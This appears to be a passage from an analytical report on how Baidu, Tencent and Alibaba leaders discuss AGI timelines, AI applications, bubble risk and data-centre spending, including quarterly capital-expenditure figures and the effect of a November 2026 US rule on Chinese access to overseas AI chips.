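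Low scores aren't decisive either, because AI abilities are so uneven. Anthropic's announcement also describes the new model solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Very few people could do either, yet the same model fails on most of the freelance projects. The phrase "as smart as a human" doesn't specify how to weigh black hole physics against drawing floor plans. AGI could be close if great strengths can make up for weaknesses, but a long way off if it has to match people at nearly everything.

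A hypothetical example shows how far this evidence might reasonably move someone. An observer in 2024 is 80% confident that AGI will not arrive before May 2034. She thinks a jump from 2.5% to 41.3% is four times as likely if AGI is coming before then as it is if Li is right. After she sees the jump, the weights on the two possibilities are equal (0.8 × 1 for Li's estimate and 0.2 × 4 for earlier AGI), so her confidence in Li's estimate should fall to 50%. The factor of four is a guess, and someone who thinks freelance projects have little to do with AGI would choose a smaller one. But a factor below one would be odd, so the estimate looks weaker now than when Li made it.

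### Applications first, from 2023 to 2026

Li began arguing for putting applications first before he gave his AGI estimate, and he has repeated the argument much more often. He told Time that he had publicly urged people to focus on applications since early 2023, when everyone's attention was on Baidu's own chatbot, Ernie. In November 2023, a month after Baidu released its latest model, he called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). He was objecting to too many companies building similar models, so the remark is less at odds with Baidu's own release than it sounds.

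In Paris he presented the argument as a national difference. American and European companies were trying to build the most advanced model, he said, while people in China were increasingly asking what the "super app" of the AI age would be, even though China had hundreds of models too (Fan, 2024). Li pointed out that successful mobile apps have hundreds of millions of daily users and that no app built around AI came close, in China or anywhere else. He also thought that work on applications would improve the underlying models, Yicai Global reported. He repeated the call to compete on applications at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July and at Baidu's developer conference, Create, in April 2025.

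Li's warnings about a bubble changed more than his advice did. In 2024 he compared the AI industry with the dot-com boom of the 1990s and predicted that about 1% of the companies would become huge and create tremendous value, which was a warning to investors in AI start-ups. He said the industry was already going through a shake-out, and he didn't seem especially worried about it.

By November 2025, Li was worried about how the AI industry divides its income. He described the industry to Time as a pyramid in which chips capture most of the value, models perhaps a tenth, and applications even less. Unless that changed, he said, AI would be "just a bubble" and would burst sooner or later.

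This shape could be a problem, as some invented numbers show. Suppose chip makers sell 100 worth of AI chips each year, while customers pay model companies 10 and application companies 5. If the chips last five years, each year's purchases need to bring in at least 20 a year, before electricity and salaries, but customers are paying only 15. If the purchases continue at the same rate, customers will eventually have to pay at least 100 a year, or investors will lose money. A pyramid like this is normal early in a construction boom, when the equipment is in place but most of the customers haven't arrived. It also leaves out some benefits, such as the money a retailer saves by using AI to plan its own deliveries, which isn't recorded as a sale at the application layer. Li's pyramid therefore shows that the spending depends on future growth, which may still come.

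At the APEC summit on 17 November 2026, Li said that most companies spending on AI had yet to see much increase in revenue or profit, and that if nobody fixed this, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality" (AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026)). Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports that on the same panel, the founder of the robot maker Unitree called the moment "most exciting", while Li called it "most urgent". Li still described AI as an inevitable trend.

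Li also said that applications had spread less than expected despite rapid progress in models and rising token use, according to TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026). Wu had cited token growth in 2025 as a sign of how fast AI was moving, but Li saw token growth without more profit as part of the problem.

Li attributed the missing profits to companies adding AI without changing how they work. In a speech at Baidu World five days before the summit, quoted by 证券时报, he said that if AI is the new electricity, then the "intelligent organisation" is the new factory. A factory owner who replaces the motor but keeps the old layout gets little benefit. Two months earlier, Wu had also used the electricity analogy, to argue that the power stations must come first. The analogy can support either view, because electrification needed both power stations and redesigned factories,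 and it doesn't show which of them is holding AI back in 2026.

Li advised organising work around tasks that cross job boundaries, recording what employees know so that colleagues and agents can reuse it, and measuring the results of each process. He offered Baidu as an example. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026) reports that the number of agents active there each day rose in a year from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. These figures prove little by Li's own standard, because they measure activity and he had said that profit is what matters. Baidu's revenue in the latest quarter was slightly lower than a year before.

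Li's account of Baidu's mistakes is more convincing. He said that the company at first let its departments train their own models, which scattered its resources, and later gave the job to one specialist team. He had criticised the same kind of duplication across the industry in 2023. 第一财经's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026) summarises the conversation at Baidu World in which Li described this to Yang Yuanqing, the head of the computer maker Lenovo. The two men also agreed that it was too early to judge AI by its return on investment. Less than a week later, Li called profits the most urgent issue. A manager who heard both talks could reasonably have been confused, though Li may have meant that a single company should experiment freely while the industry as a whole must eventually cover its costs.

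### What the argument assumes about AGI

The application-first argument has three main premises: models get cheaper quickly, they become interchangeable, and customers pay for results. All three could be true regardless of when AGI arrives.

Li said in Dubai in February 2025 that the cost of language models had fallen by more than 90%. An application that earns 4 yuan from each customer and uses 10 yuan of computing loses money, but after a 90% fall in cost it makes 3 yuan per customer. The company that sells access to the model then needs ten times as much use to keep the same revenue. Cheap models therefore favour application companies, at least until competitors copy the application. Falling costs are, if anything, a small reason to expect AGI sooner rather than later, because they come partly from more efficient methods, which also let a laboratory train a stronger model for the same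 money. Li still said at the same event that companies could not stop investing, according to Fortune (2025).

Li doesn't think models are identical. He told Time that no model would be best at everything, and that Baidu had trained Ernie 5.0 for the jobs it cared about, such as search and the "digital humans" that sell goods in live video. But he argues that developers have many models to choose from and should use whichever creates more value than it costs. Baidu now runs a "Token Exchange", which connects suppliers of tokens with customers, and such a market works best when buyers don't much mind whose model they get.

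Customers should care which model they use for difficult work. In October 2025, the six agents on the Remote Labor Index all scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, so the choice of agent made little difference. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A customer would therefore get about twice as many hard projects done with the best model. For routine jobs, such as answering shoppers' common questions, many models are probably good enough, and the range of such jobs grows as the weaker models improve.

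Li also expects only a few foundation models to survive. Their developers might then raise prices and take back much of the value that he wants applications to capture. His argument therefore depends on those developers continuing to compete, or on open-weight models remaining good enough substitutes.

Wu's remarks are the best evidence that this premise doesn't depend on AGI being distant. On a call with investors in February 2025, he named AGI as Alibaba's primary objective and also said that the differences between models were narrowing. But he concluded that the profits would go to the cloud. Interchangeable models are bad for companies that sell only models, and it takes a separate argument to show whether applications or data centres benefit.

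The least controversial premise is that customers pay for results. A restaurant owner cares whether her accounts are correct and what they cost, and would still care if an AGI did them. A more capable system would deliver more results, so this premise gives companies a reason to pursue AGI as well as to build applications.

The date of AGI affects Li's conclusion that most of the opportunity lies with application companies. If one general model could do the whole job from a spoken request, the restaurant owner might not need a separate accounting application. Wu predicted something like this when he said that models would find or write software for people as needed. Li's business case therefore depends partly on his doubts about a single model for every purpose. AGI could still arrive eventually, but application companies need time to earn back their costs before a general model can replace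 their products.

His remark about Einstein is a partial answer. Knowledge of the problem would remain valuable even if intelligence became cheap, and companies that work closely with factories or hospitals learn about problems that model developers have never heard of. But a factory usually knows its own problems better than its software supplier does. If a model were general enough, the factory could describe those problems to it directly and keep the savings.

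## Tencent's statements: patience, products and few dates

### Electricity and the light bulb

Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, told shareholders in May 2023 that he had first seen AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity but now saw it as one that came once every few hundred years, like electricity. He therefore saw no need to hurry. In the long run, he said, it hadn't mattered much who produced the light bulb a month earlier, and companies should build up their algorithms, computing power, data and, above all, uses for AI. Li (2023), in *Pony Ma*, a report for TMTPost, also quotes his complaint that many companies were too hasty, seemingly to lift their share prices. Two months earlier, Tencent's management had told analysts that AI was "not a business threat that we must tackle immediately", according to He and Yang (2023), in *Tencent*.

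The light bulb argument works if a latecomer loses only the sales it misses while catching up, since one month is less than a thousandth of a century of selling light bulbs. The argument is weaker if early customers stay with the first product they try. That effect can be strong, as it is with WeChat, which people use partly because their friends do. Ma was probably right about a month, but a delay of a year or two could do much more harm.

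At a staff meeting in a Shenzhen stadium in January 2024, Pony Ma said Tencent wasn't the most advanced company in AI but had kept up with the leading group and wasn't too far behind. He was harsher about games, saying Tencent had been resting on its laurels, as Ye (2024) reported for Reuters. Pandaily's *Tencent CEO Pony Ma's Annual Conference Speech Exposed* adds that he wanted to put Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, into all of the company's products.

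Ma also said at that meeting that no large applications built around AI would appear in the short term. *三年态度大变，对于AI马化腾不想再等了* (何, 2026) includes the remark in a collection of Ma's speeches. This is the closest Ma came to a forecast about timing, but it concerns products, and he didn't say how long the short term was. Tencent launched WorkBuddy, a workplace agent, 26 months later, and by November 2026 it had more than 10 million daily users.

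His message changed little at the next two annual staff meetings. In January 2025 he was optimistic about AI's effect on advertising and asked every business group to put models into products. In January 2026 he said that each company had its own "genes", that Tencent's way was to advance steadily, and that it would follow its own pace in AI.

### What Lau and Mitchell told investors

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, and James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, explain the company's AI plans to investors every quarter. On the March 2026 earnings call, Lau gave the fullest account of the reasoning behind these plans. He said that when generative AI appeared, Tencent first used it to strengthen its existing businesses, because stronger businesses could pay for new AI products.

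Advertising is the clearest example. Tencent's advertising model predicts who will respond to each advertisement. Better predictions bring more sales from the same number of views, so advertisers will pay more for each view. In November 2025, Mitchell reported that the average price had risen as Tencent enlarged this model, and that advertising revenue had risen 21%. He also introduced a tool that automatically chooses an advertisement's audience, bid and placement.

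But AI did not produce all of this growth. Mitchell said on the same call that Tencent was also showing more advertisements. Lau later compared Tencent's 19% advertising growth in 2025 with 14% for the Chinese industry, but the extra advertising space may explain part of that gap. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue again grew 19%, but the gross margin fell from 57% to 52%. Tencent blamed the costs of running AI and launching a short-drama service. Mitchell said advertising would have grown more slowly without the unexpected success of those dramas.

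The evidence from games is weaker. Lau said that AI helps Tencent produce game content faster and supplies virtual teammates, which he called one reason why its games revenue grew 22% in 2025 while the global industry grew 7%. However, newly acquired studios and a one-off boost from a new release also raised overseas revenue that year. Overseas revenue then fell 9% in the third quarter of 2026, but that is not evidence that the AI had become worse. AI features are at least popular with players. 张 (2026), in *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%*, reports that an AI companion in Honor of Kings had a daily usage rate of 80%.

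Lau also argued in March 2026 that AI was unlikely to displace Tencent's main businesses. He listed six features that protect a business, including network effects, licences and private data. He said that people use Weixin to reach other people, and that players enjoy competing against humans, just as sports fans prefer to watch human athletes. He also said that payment services need licences that are hard to get, and that games would benefit if AI gave people more free time.

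Most of these reasons would still hold if AI became very capable. An AGI couldn't replace the relatives in a user's family chat, and it would still need a licence to run a payment network. Lau could therefore expect very capable AI and still be confident about Weixin.

Lau's most ambitious product forecast concerns an agent inside Weixin. In November 2025, he described a "blue sky scenario" in which the agent would learn what a user wants from conversations and reading habits, find it through one of Weixin's mini programs (small apps that run inside the main one), then order and pay for it. AllMind's transcript attributes this answer to Mitchell, but its speaker labels are unreliable, and Longport attributes the answer to Lau. Lau said development was at a very early stage and that Tencent would probably add functions one by one.

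A year later, a test version called Xiaowei had 30 million daily users. 第一财经's *腾讯选择做AI公司* (2026) reports that Tencent's management hoped Xiaowei would add 10% or 20% to Weixin's revenue, which is several hundred billion yuan a year, and expected it to be far more capable in about 18 months. That dates the forecast to roughly May 2028, but Tencent gave no measure of "far more capable".

On returns, Lau pointed investors to the example of Tencent Cloud, which entered the market late and lost money for years. In 2022 Tencent gave up low-value work such as reselling other companies' products, and lost several quarters of growth as a result. The cloud business broke even in 2024 and made an adjusted operating profit of RMB 5 billion in 2025. Lau described the early losses as a fixed sum needed to start a business, and said he viewed spending on new AI products in the same way. He called this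 competing "on our own terms and pace".

The comparison is encouraging, but the amount Tencent will spend on AI doesn't look fixed yet. Tencent spent RMB 18 billion on Hunyuan and its Yuanbao chatbot in 2025, and planned to more than double its spending on new AI products in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, a wider group of new AI products lost RMB 15.2 billion, or about RMB 61 billion at an annual rate. If Weixin's revenue were RMB 300 billion and a successful Xiaowei raised it by 20%, the extra RMB 60 billion would only about cover losses at that rate, before Xiaowei's own additional costs.

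### From "not really behind" to "a bit late"

In November 2025, an analyst asked Lau whether Tencent was being too timid and might lose the market for AI applications to competitors with better models or more equipment. Lau answered that Tencent had enough AI chips for its own use, that no Chinese company had a decisively better model, and that "we don't believe we are really behind". In March 2026 he conceded that Tencent was "not the first mover" in language models, but said that it had rebuilt the team and was now improving its models faster.

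Ma was more candid at the shareholder meeting in May 2026. He said Tencent had thought a year earlier that it was aboard the boat, then found that the boat was leaking. Now it was standing on the boat but couldn't yet sit down, and he hoped the boat would go faster. Lau's denial came about halfway through the year Ma described. Either Tencent's leaders discovered the problem after November, or Lau knew and gave investors a more favourable picture.

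Dowson Tong, who runs the cloud and business-services group, answered the same criticism at a conference in Beijing in June. He said that some of Tencent's business lines had moved quickly and others slowly, and that some projects had failed. He called AI a long-distance race in which Tencent's many products would give its models useful information. 信報's *被指AI做慢了* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI had written most of Tencent's code that year.

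In August, Tong wrote in an internal magazine that it was impossible not to feel some anxiety. He said that Tencent had rebuilt Hunyuan several times and that a severe company-wide shortage of computing power had slowed both model training and products, according to 第一财经. This is hard to reconcile with Lau's assurance nine months earlier that Tencent had enough chips for its own use. Demand may have jumped since then, because agents use far more computing power than chatbots, or the supply may have been enough only for modest plans. Tong still concluded that starting early might not matter most, because the "second half" of AI had only just begun and the companies that lasted would find new opportunities.

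Ma sounded much more urgent on 11 November 2026, at a staff meeting for Tencent's 28th anniversary. He told employees that the waves had already reached them and they had to stop fighting on land and learn to fight at sea. He wanted perhaps half of the staff in the core businesses to defend them using AI while the other half pursued new ones. 证券时报 quotes him as admitting that "frankly, it is already a bit late". He meant late in choosing and preparing people for the change, not that Tencent had lost the race to build models.

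According to a longer, unofficial text of the speech that circulated online, Ma gave one reason for the change. He said that people had first expected AI to hurt search engines badly, and then Google seemed to be holding up, but by this year the danger was clear. In its own notes of the meeting, Tencent called adopting AI a matter of survival and warned that a company that didn't invest now might never get the chance to take part.

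Some of this urgency was for effect. Ma said he wanted to be harsher than usual, and managers who want to reorganise a company have a reason to frighten its staff. He may have frightened them more than he intended, because his remark about halves started a rumour that Tencent would lay off 50% of its employees. Tencent's public relations director denied it, according to Yicai Global's *Companies Must Embrace AI or Risk Being Left Behind, Tencent Execs Say*.

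But Lau also admitted to investors a week later that, until the release of two recent Hunyuan models, Hy3 and Hy4, Tencent hadn't been sure its spending on training would produce a valuable model. Now, he said, "we can tick the box". He also acknowledged that Yuanbao had been less successful than expected. TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) reports that Tencent had cut its spending on the app and was improving its capabilities instead of chasing more users. Lau judged AI investment by whether it produced useful products, which should lead to usage, then revenue and eventually profit.

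WorkBuddy is doing better on that test. Lau said its revenue over the previous seven days came to more than $500 million at an annual rate, or roughly $10 million for the week. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, points out that the week may have been unusually busy because it fell around the launch of Hy4 and the end of a free offer. The figure is also gross revenue, which may include money that Tencent passes on to the makers of other models WorkBuddy uses.

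WorkBuddy had also changed Lau's mind about selling software to Chinese companies, a market he had long treated with caution. He said customers can't easily pirate a cloud service, and WorkBuddy does enough different jobs to be worth paying for. Some users were spending as much as RMB 40,000 a month on tokens, whereas ordinary business software charges a fixed subscription. He compared this to games, which had also escaped piracy by moving online and earned more once keen players could buy as many virtual items as they liked.

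Tencent's leaders still showed some patience. In the November notes, they promised to weigh spending against returns and stay within the company's means. They also returned to Ma's comparison of AI with electricity, saying AI was at the stage when people had electric light but no appliances or electric factories. In 2023, Ma had used the comparison to explain why a month didn't matter, but three and a half years later he and his colleagues used it to explain why everyone should start moving at once.

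### Silence, patience and scepticism about AGI

Ma, Lau, Mitchell and Tong don't discuss AGI in any of these remarks, so they give no date for it and express no doubt that it will come. Yao Shunyu, who joined Tencent in 2025 and is its chief AI scientist, does discuss AGI but doesn't give a date either.

At the same June 2026 conference where Tong spoke, Yao said that the most important task in the second half of AI was to build a long-term AGI organisation in China. It would need solid basic work on training models, products that create value for people, and research into new methods. He said he had chosen Tencent partly because it was candid and ran on trust instead of metrics. These remarks don't indicate when he expects AGI.

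He came closest to a timeline claim when he mentioned people in Silicon Valley who think AI will take everyone's job within two years. Yicai Global's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'* gives his response in English as "That is one view", which he contrasted with Tencent's view that AI is "a long-term game". His remarks distance Tencent from a forecast of mass unemployment by mid-2028, but they don't rule out AGI by 2030, or even by 2028 if employers are slow to adopt it.

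Yao also compared AI in 2026 to the personal computer in the 1970s, when everybody seemed to be copying the same thing. He expected more variety, including robots, and didn't think that ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be the only super apps. Yao used the comparison to make a point about how many uses people had yet to find, though it might suggest a slow path to AGI, since personal computers took decades to spread.

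The dates Tencent's leaders give are for products, such as the 18-month forecast for Xiaowei, and for spending. Mitchell expects capital expenditure to start falling after 2027. Lau has also said that American chip restrictions will slow AI down until Chinese suppliers catch up, according to 财新's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). He didn't say where AI progress will lead or when.

A company's silence about AGI doesn't show what its executives believe about it. Investors mostly ask about revenue and costs, but that explains only part of the silence, since Wu brought up AGI himself when an analyst asked about Alibaba's spending in February 2025. Lau talked about chips, recruitment and the next model when an analyst asked him that November whether Tencent was spending too little. His choice of answer may reflect his expectations for AI less than his view of what would persuade investors.

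A company's patience reflects how much it thinks a delay would hurt it, which is loosely connected to its expectations about AGI. If some measure of the best models' ability doubles every year, a company that is always one month behind will have models about 94% as good as the leader's. If ability doubles every month, as it might once AI could improve itself quickly, the same delay leaves the company at 50%. Ma's light bulb remark fits gradual progress better than it fits Wu's self-iteration, so it is weak evidence that in 2023 Ma didn't expect anything like self-iteration soon. His urgency in 2026 might mean that he now expects faster progress, but competition from other companies' products would explain it equally well.

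Robin Li has expressed scepticism about AGI, meaning a belief that it is far away or will never arrive. Tencent's leaders have said nothing comparable. Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of "huge pain" ahead as AI advances* reports that Ma wrote in the preface to a company report that AI could greatly improve human welfare but "could also inflict huge pain". According to the November 2026 notes, AI is capable of exponential growth and people must stay in control of it.

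None of this shows that Ma believes in AGI, because a technology can transform society without matching human intelligence, as electricity did. Tencent's remarks about the limits of current systems don't show that he doubts it either. In November 2026, management said that AI couldn't yet handle the whole process of developing a game, but someone who expected AGI in 2030 could have said the same.

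## What the three companies spend and what chip supply allows

### The RMB 380 billion pledge

On 24 February 2025, four days after Wu told analysts that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective, the company pledged to invest at least RMB 380 billion ($53 billion) over three years in cloud computing and AI infrastructure, mostly data centres and their equipment. Alibaba (2025) said this was more than it had spent on AI and cloud in the previous decade. The pledge averages about RMB 127 billion a year, at least triple the average for that decade. The announcement also called AGI the company's primary "long-term" objective, which sounds less urgent than Wu's statement to analysts.

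Alibaba had made a similar pledge before. In April 2020 it said it would invest RMB 200 billion in cloud infrastructure over three years, about half of the company's revenue in its 2019 fiscal year, according to *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud* (Huang, 2020). The 2025 pledge is about 37% of revenue in the year to March 2026, so the earlier one was larger relative to the company's size. Alibaba made the 2020 pledge more than two years before ChatGPT came out, when rapid growth in ordinary cloud computing was enough of a reason to invest.

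Spending began roughly on schedule. Alibaba's chief financial officer, Toby Xu, said in the September 2025 results that the company had spent about RMB 120 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters. On the earnings call that November, managers said that RMB 380 billion might be "on the low side". They also mentioned supply constraints and said it was hard to estimate the revenue the spending would bring, according to MarketBeat (2025). Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* adds that any increase would depend on the supply chain and on demand, neither of which is a measure of progress towards AGI.

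Alibaba then sped up its spending. Its capital expenditure in the June and September quarters of 2025 and 2026 adds up to RMB 188 billion, about half of the RMB 380 billion it pledged. Alibaba would reach its target if the other eight quarters of the three-year period averaged RMB 24 billion, less than half of what it spent in the latest quarter. These figures include some equipment for other businesses, but the company will probably still pass the target comfortably.

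Alibaba can't fund this spending out of current earnings. In the June quarter of 2026, it took in RMB 22.9 billion of cash from its operations and spent about three times as much on equipment and buildings (Alibaba, 2026). That August it raised about HK$80 billion by selling new shares, with all the proceeds going to AI (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Wu expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

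On the same call, in November 2026, Wu said Alibaba might reduce its overall investment plan and its long-term target for computing capacity because new American rules could limit what it was able to build. He didn't suggest that he had become less optimistic about AI. A year earlier, the company had thought the plan might be too small to meet customers' demand for computing.

### The energy target for 2032

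The long-term target began as a forecast in Wu's September 2025 speech that Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year, or a doubling every three years. Computing would grow faster than energy use because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If the work done per unit of energy also doubled every three years, computing would grow about a hundredfold over the decade.

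Wu's newer target of more than 20 gigawatts by 2032 may be almost the same plan as the earlier one, though it sounded much more ambitious. Reaching 20 gigawatts from the roughly 5 gigawatts that Goldman Sachs estimates for 2026 also requires growth of 26% a year. The two targets match if Alibaba had about 2 gigawatts in 2022, but that figure is a guess. They also measure slightly different things, since a data centre doesn't always use all the power available to it.

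Growth of 26% a year is well below the 53% growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue when Wu warned that he might cut the target. A company would need roughly this much capacity to keep up with demand from its current customers, even if it never expected to build ASI.

### Spending as a share of revenue

Alibaba's pledge of RMB 127 billion a year is about 65% more than Tencent was spending when Alibaba announced it. Tencent reported capital expenditure of about RMB 76.8 billion for 2024. Although Alibaba talked about superintelligence and Tencent about patience, they were devoting about the same share of revenue to equipment. Alibaba's RMB 127 billion is 12% of its revenue of RMB 1,023.7 billion in the year to March 2026, and Tencent spent 12% of its 2024 revenue of RMB 660.3 billion.

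Both look small next to the largest American companies. Alphabet, which owns Google and its cloud business, reported capital expenditure of about $52.5 billion for 2024, roughly what Alibaba had promised to spend over three years. That was 15% of Alphabet's revenue, not much higher than the Chinese companies' percentages, so the gap in spending mainly reflects Alphabet's much larger size.

The table shows more recent quarterly figures, in billions of RMB. Free cash flow is roughly the cash left from operations after capital expenditure.

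| Company and quarter | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Apr–Jun 2025 | 247.7 | 38.7 | 16% | −18.8 |
| Alibaba, Jul–Sep 2025 | 247.8 | 31.5 | 13% | −21.8 |
| Tencent, Jul–Sep 2025 | 192.9 | 13.0 | 7% | +58.5 |
| Baidu, Jul–Sep 2025 | 31.2 | 3.4 | 11% | −2.2 |
| Alibaba, Apr–Jun 2026 | 269.0 | 67.7 | 25% | −44.7 |
| Alibaba, Jul–Sep 2026 | 271.5 | 50.5 | 19% | −34.5 |
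| Tencent, Jul–Sep 2026 | 207.3 | 81.4 | 39% | −69.1 |

In the third quarter of 2025, Alibaba ranked first in spending and Tencent was far behind, as their statements would suggest. A year later, Tencent was spending more than Alibaba in total and twice as much as a share of revenue. Tencent spent RMB 166.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from RMB 59.6 billion in the same months of 2025. It went from net cash of RMB 102.4 billion in September 2025 to net debt of RMB 13.7 billion.

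Baidu spent 11% of its revenue on equipment in a quarter when Alibaba spent 13%, although Li doubted that AGI in the strong sense existed at all. Baidu's equipment spending is calculated as its operating cash flow of RMB 1.26 billion minus its free cash flow, both from Finviz's *Baidu Q3 Earnings & Revenues Beat Estimates Despite Y/Y Decline*. Baidu can't compete on total spending, though, because its entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was less than two-fifths of what Tencent spent on data centres.

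Baidu had about RMB 296 billion in cash and investments, before subtracting its debts, in September 2025. In its results for 2025, it announced its first dividend policy and authorised up to $5 billion of share repurchases, about ten times its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025, though the authorisation doesn't oblige it to buy any shares. Alibaba was selling new shares to pay for AI within the year. This contrast fits their leaders' statements about AGI better than the spending ratios do. It also fits the simpler explanation that Alibaba's cloud had customers waiting and Baidu's managers saw fewer good uses for the money.

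### What the accounts count as spending

The companies' full-year figures don't cover exactly the same months, because Alibaba's fiscal year ends in March. Its fiscal 2026 includes nine months of 2025. Quarterly figures avoid this problem but are more sensitive to the timing of spending. Alibaba's spending fell by about 25% between the June and September quarters of 2026 without any change of plan, and the company names purchasing cycles as one cause of such swings.

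Tencent's figure of RMB 81.4 billion covers equipment it added to its books in the quarter, whether or not it had paid for it yet. This was 527% more than the RMB 13.0 billion it recorded a year earlier. Its cash payments rose by about 225%, from about RMB 20 billion to RMB 65.1 billion. Both sets of figures appear in 凤凰网's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026).

Neither figure includes computing that Tencent pays for in advance. 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) reports that without prepayments for computing, free cash flow would have been RMB 16.9 billion instead of minus RMB 69.1 billion. The prepayments came to about RMB 86 billion, more than the capital expenditure. Tencent counts them in its operating cash flow, where payments for owned equipment wouldn't normally go, so they are probably mostly for computing that it will rent. The prepayments and the cash Tencent paid for equipment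 total RMB 151 billion, or 73% of the quarter's revenue.

Multiplying that figure by four would give the wrong yearly rate. Mitchell said prepayments had been unusually high for two quarters and would now fall, because the company had signed long-term contracts. In some quarters the flow might reverse, as Tencent uses computing it has already paid for. Leaving out rented computing entirely would also mislead, because a company that rents its processors can train the same models as one that owns them and report far less capital expenditure.

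Higher prices also account for some of the increase in spending. Alibaba spent 60% more in the September quarter of 2026 than a year before, and again gave higher chip component prices as one of the reasons, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). If prices had risen by 30%, for example, 60% more money would buy only about 23% more equipment. Tencent's Lau also said that equipment was expensive in 2026 and 2027 and that he expected it to be much cheaper in 2028.

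### Why Tencent spent less than planned in 2025

In March 2025 Tencent told investors to expect capital expenditure at a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue. By November it had lowered its forecast to below that range but above the 2024 total of about RMB 77 billion, which would be about 10% of 2025 revenue. Third-quarter spending fell 24% from a year earlier and more than 32% from the previous quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025).

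Tencent's management blamed the company's limited spending on the supply of AI chips and said its strategy had not changed. American export controls already kept the most powerful chips out of China. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that Tencent was still deploying advanced Nvidia processors such as the H100 overseas, while chip supply limited its growth in mainland China.

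That helps explain how Lau could say at the time that Tencent had enough chips for its own use. With chips scarce, Tencent seems to have supplied its own products before its cloud customers and accepted slower cloud growth. Using chips to improve advertising or games raises the profit from businesses Tencent already has, which may well be worth more to it than renting out the same chips.

The Chinese government also made chips harder to buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Such a policy can reduce spending in the short run, while there is no equally good domestic chip, and increase it later by giving Chinese chip makers a guaranteed market.

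But chip supply can't explain all of Tencent's shortfall. Alibaba faced the same American and Chinese rules and spent RMB 31.5 billion in the quarter when Tencent spent RMB 13.0 billion. Part of that difference may come from buildings, ordinary servers or the timing of deliveries, and Alibaba also designs some of its own AI chips. Still, Tencent could probably have found ways to spend more if it had badly wanted more computing, as it showed a year later. Most likely, the shortage was real, and Tencent did not yet feel enough pressure to pay heavily to get around it.

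### The American rule of November 2026

Some Chinese companies got around the controls by renting chips in another country and training their models on them over the internet. The United States moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The rule requires data-centre operators anywhere in the world to get a licence to obtain advanced AI chips if they might provide computing to companies from China or other restricted countries, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one, according to 凤凰网. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is, so Alibaba couldn't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

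The rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance" for certain kinds of access. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the threshold. That many chips can run a popular product or train a small model, but leading laboratories use many thousands to train their largest models.

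The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). If China lost all of that third, it would need 50% more domestic computing than planned to replace it. Nvidia has also stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, although the American government had approved some sales.

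Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when a company began to lease or build data centres abroad. If some of Tencent's RMB 86 billion of prepayments was for foreign data centres, part of what it paid for may be harder to use. Lau expected Tencent's next model to take longer to train. He thought running existing models was less of a problem because they had become efficient enough for Chinese chips.

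Training a model is harder to move to weaker chips than running a finished one, because thousands of processors have to work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so slow chips or connections hold up the whole job. A company running a finished model for customers can often divide the requests among many separate groups of chips. Mitchell said that Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than he would have imagined a year earlier, and that Tencent kept adding capacity from domestic suppliers. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that he had seen no harm to the cloud business so far. But he was speaking two days after the United States announced the rule, so any harm had had little time to appear.

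Wu expected cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% in the coming year, then return to more than 50% in 2028. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) quotes him as saying that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected". He also said that it would become the main source of the cloud's growth. His forecast for 2028 depends heavily on domestic computing power, because Alibaba's own next generation of chips will only reach large-scale production during 2027 and 2028.

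The Japanese bank Mizuho called the effect on Alibaba a delay that didn't change the case for investing in the company. That is reasonable for a cloud business, where most customers who can't get a processor this year will still want one next year. A delay in training could matter far more for a company racing competitors to AGI or ASI. The analysts and executives mostly discussed the rule in terms of revenue growth, which suggests that they didn't see AI mainly as a race, at least when talking to investors.

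### What spending shows about expectations of AGI

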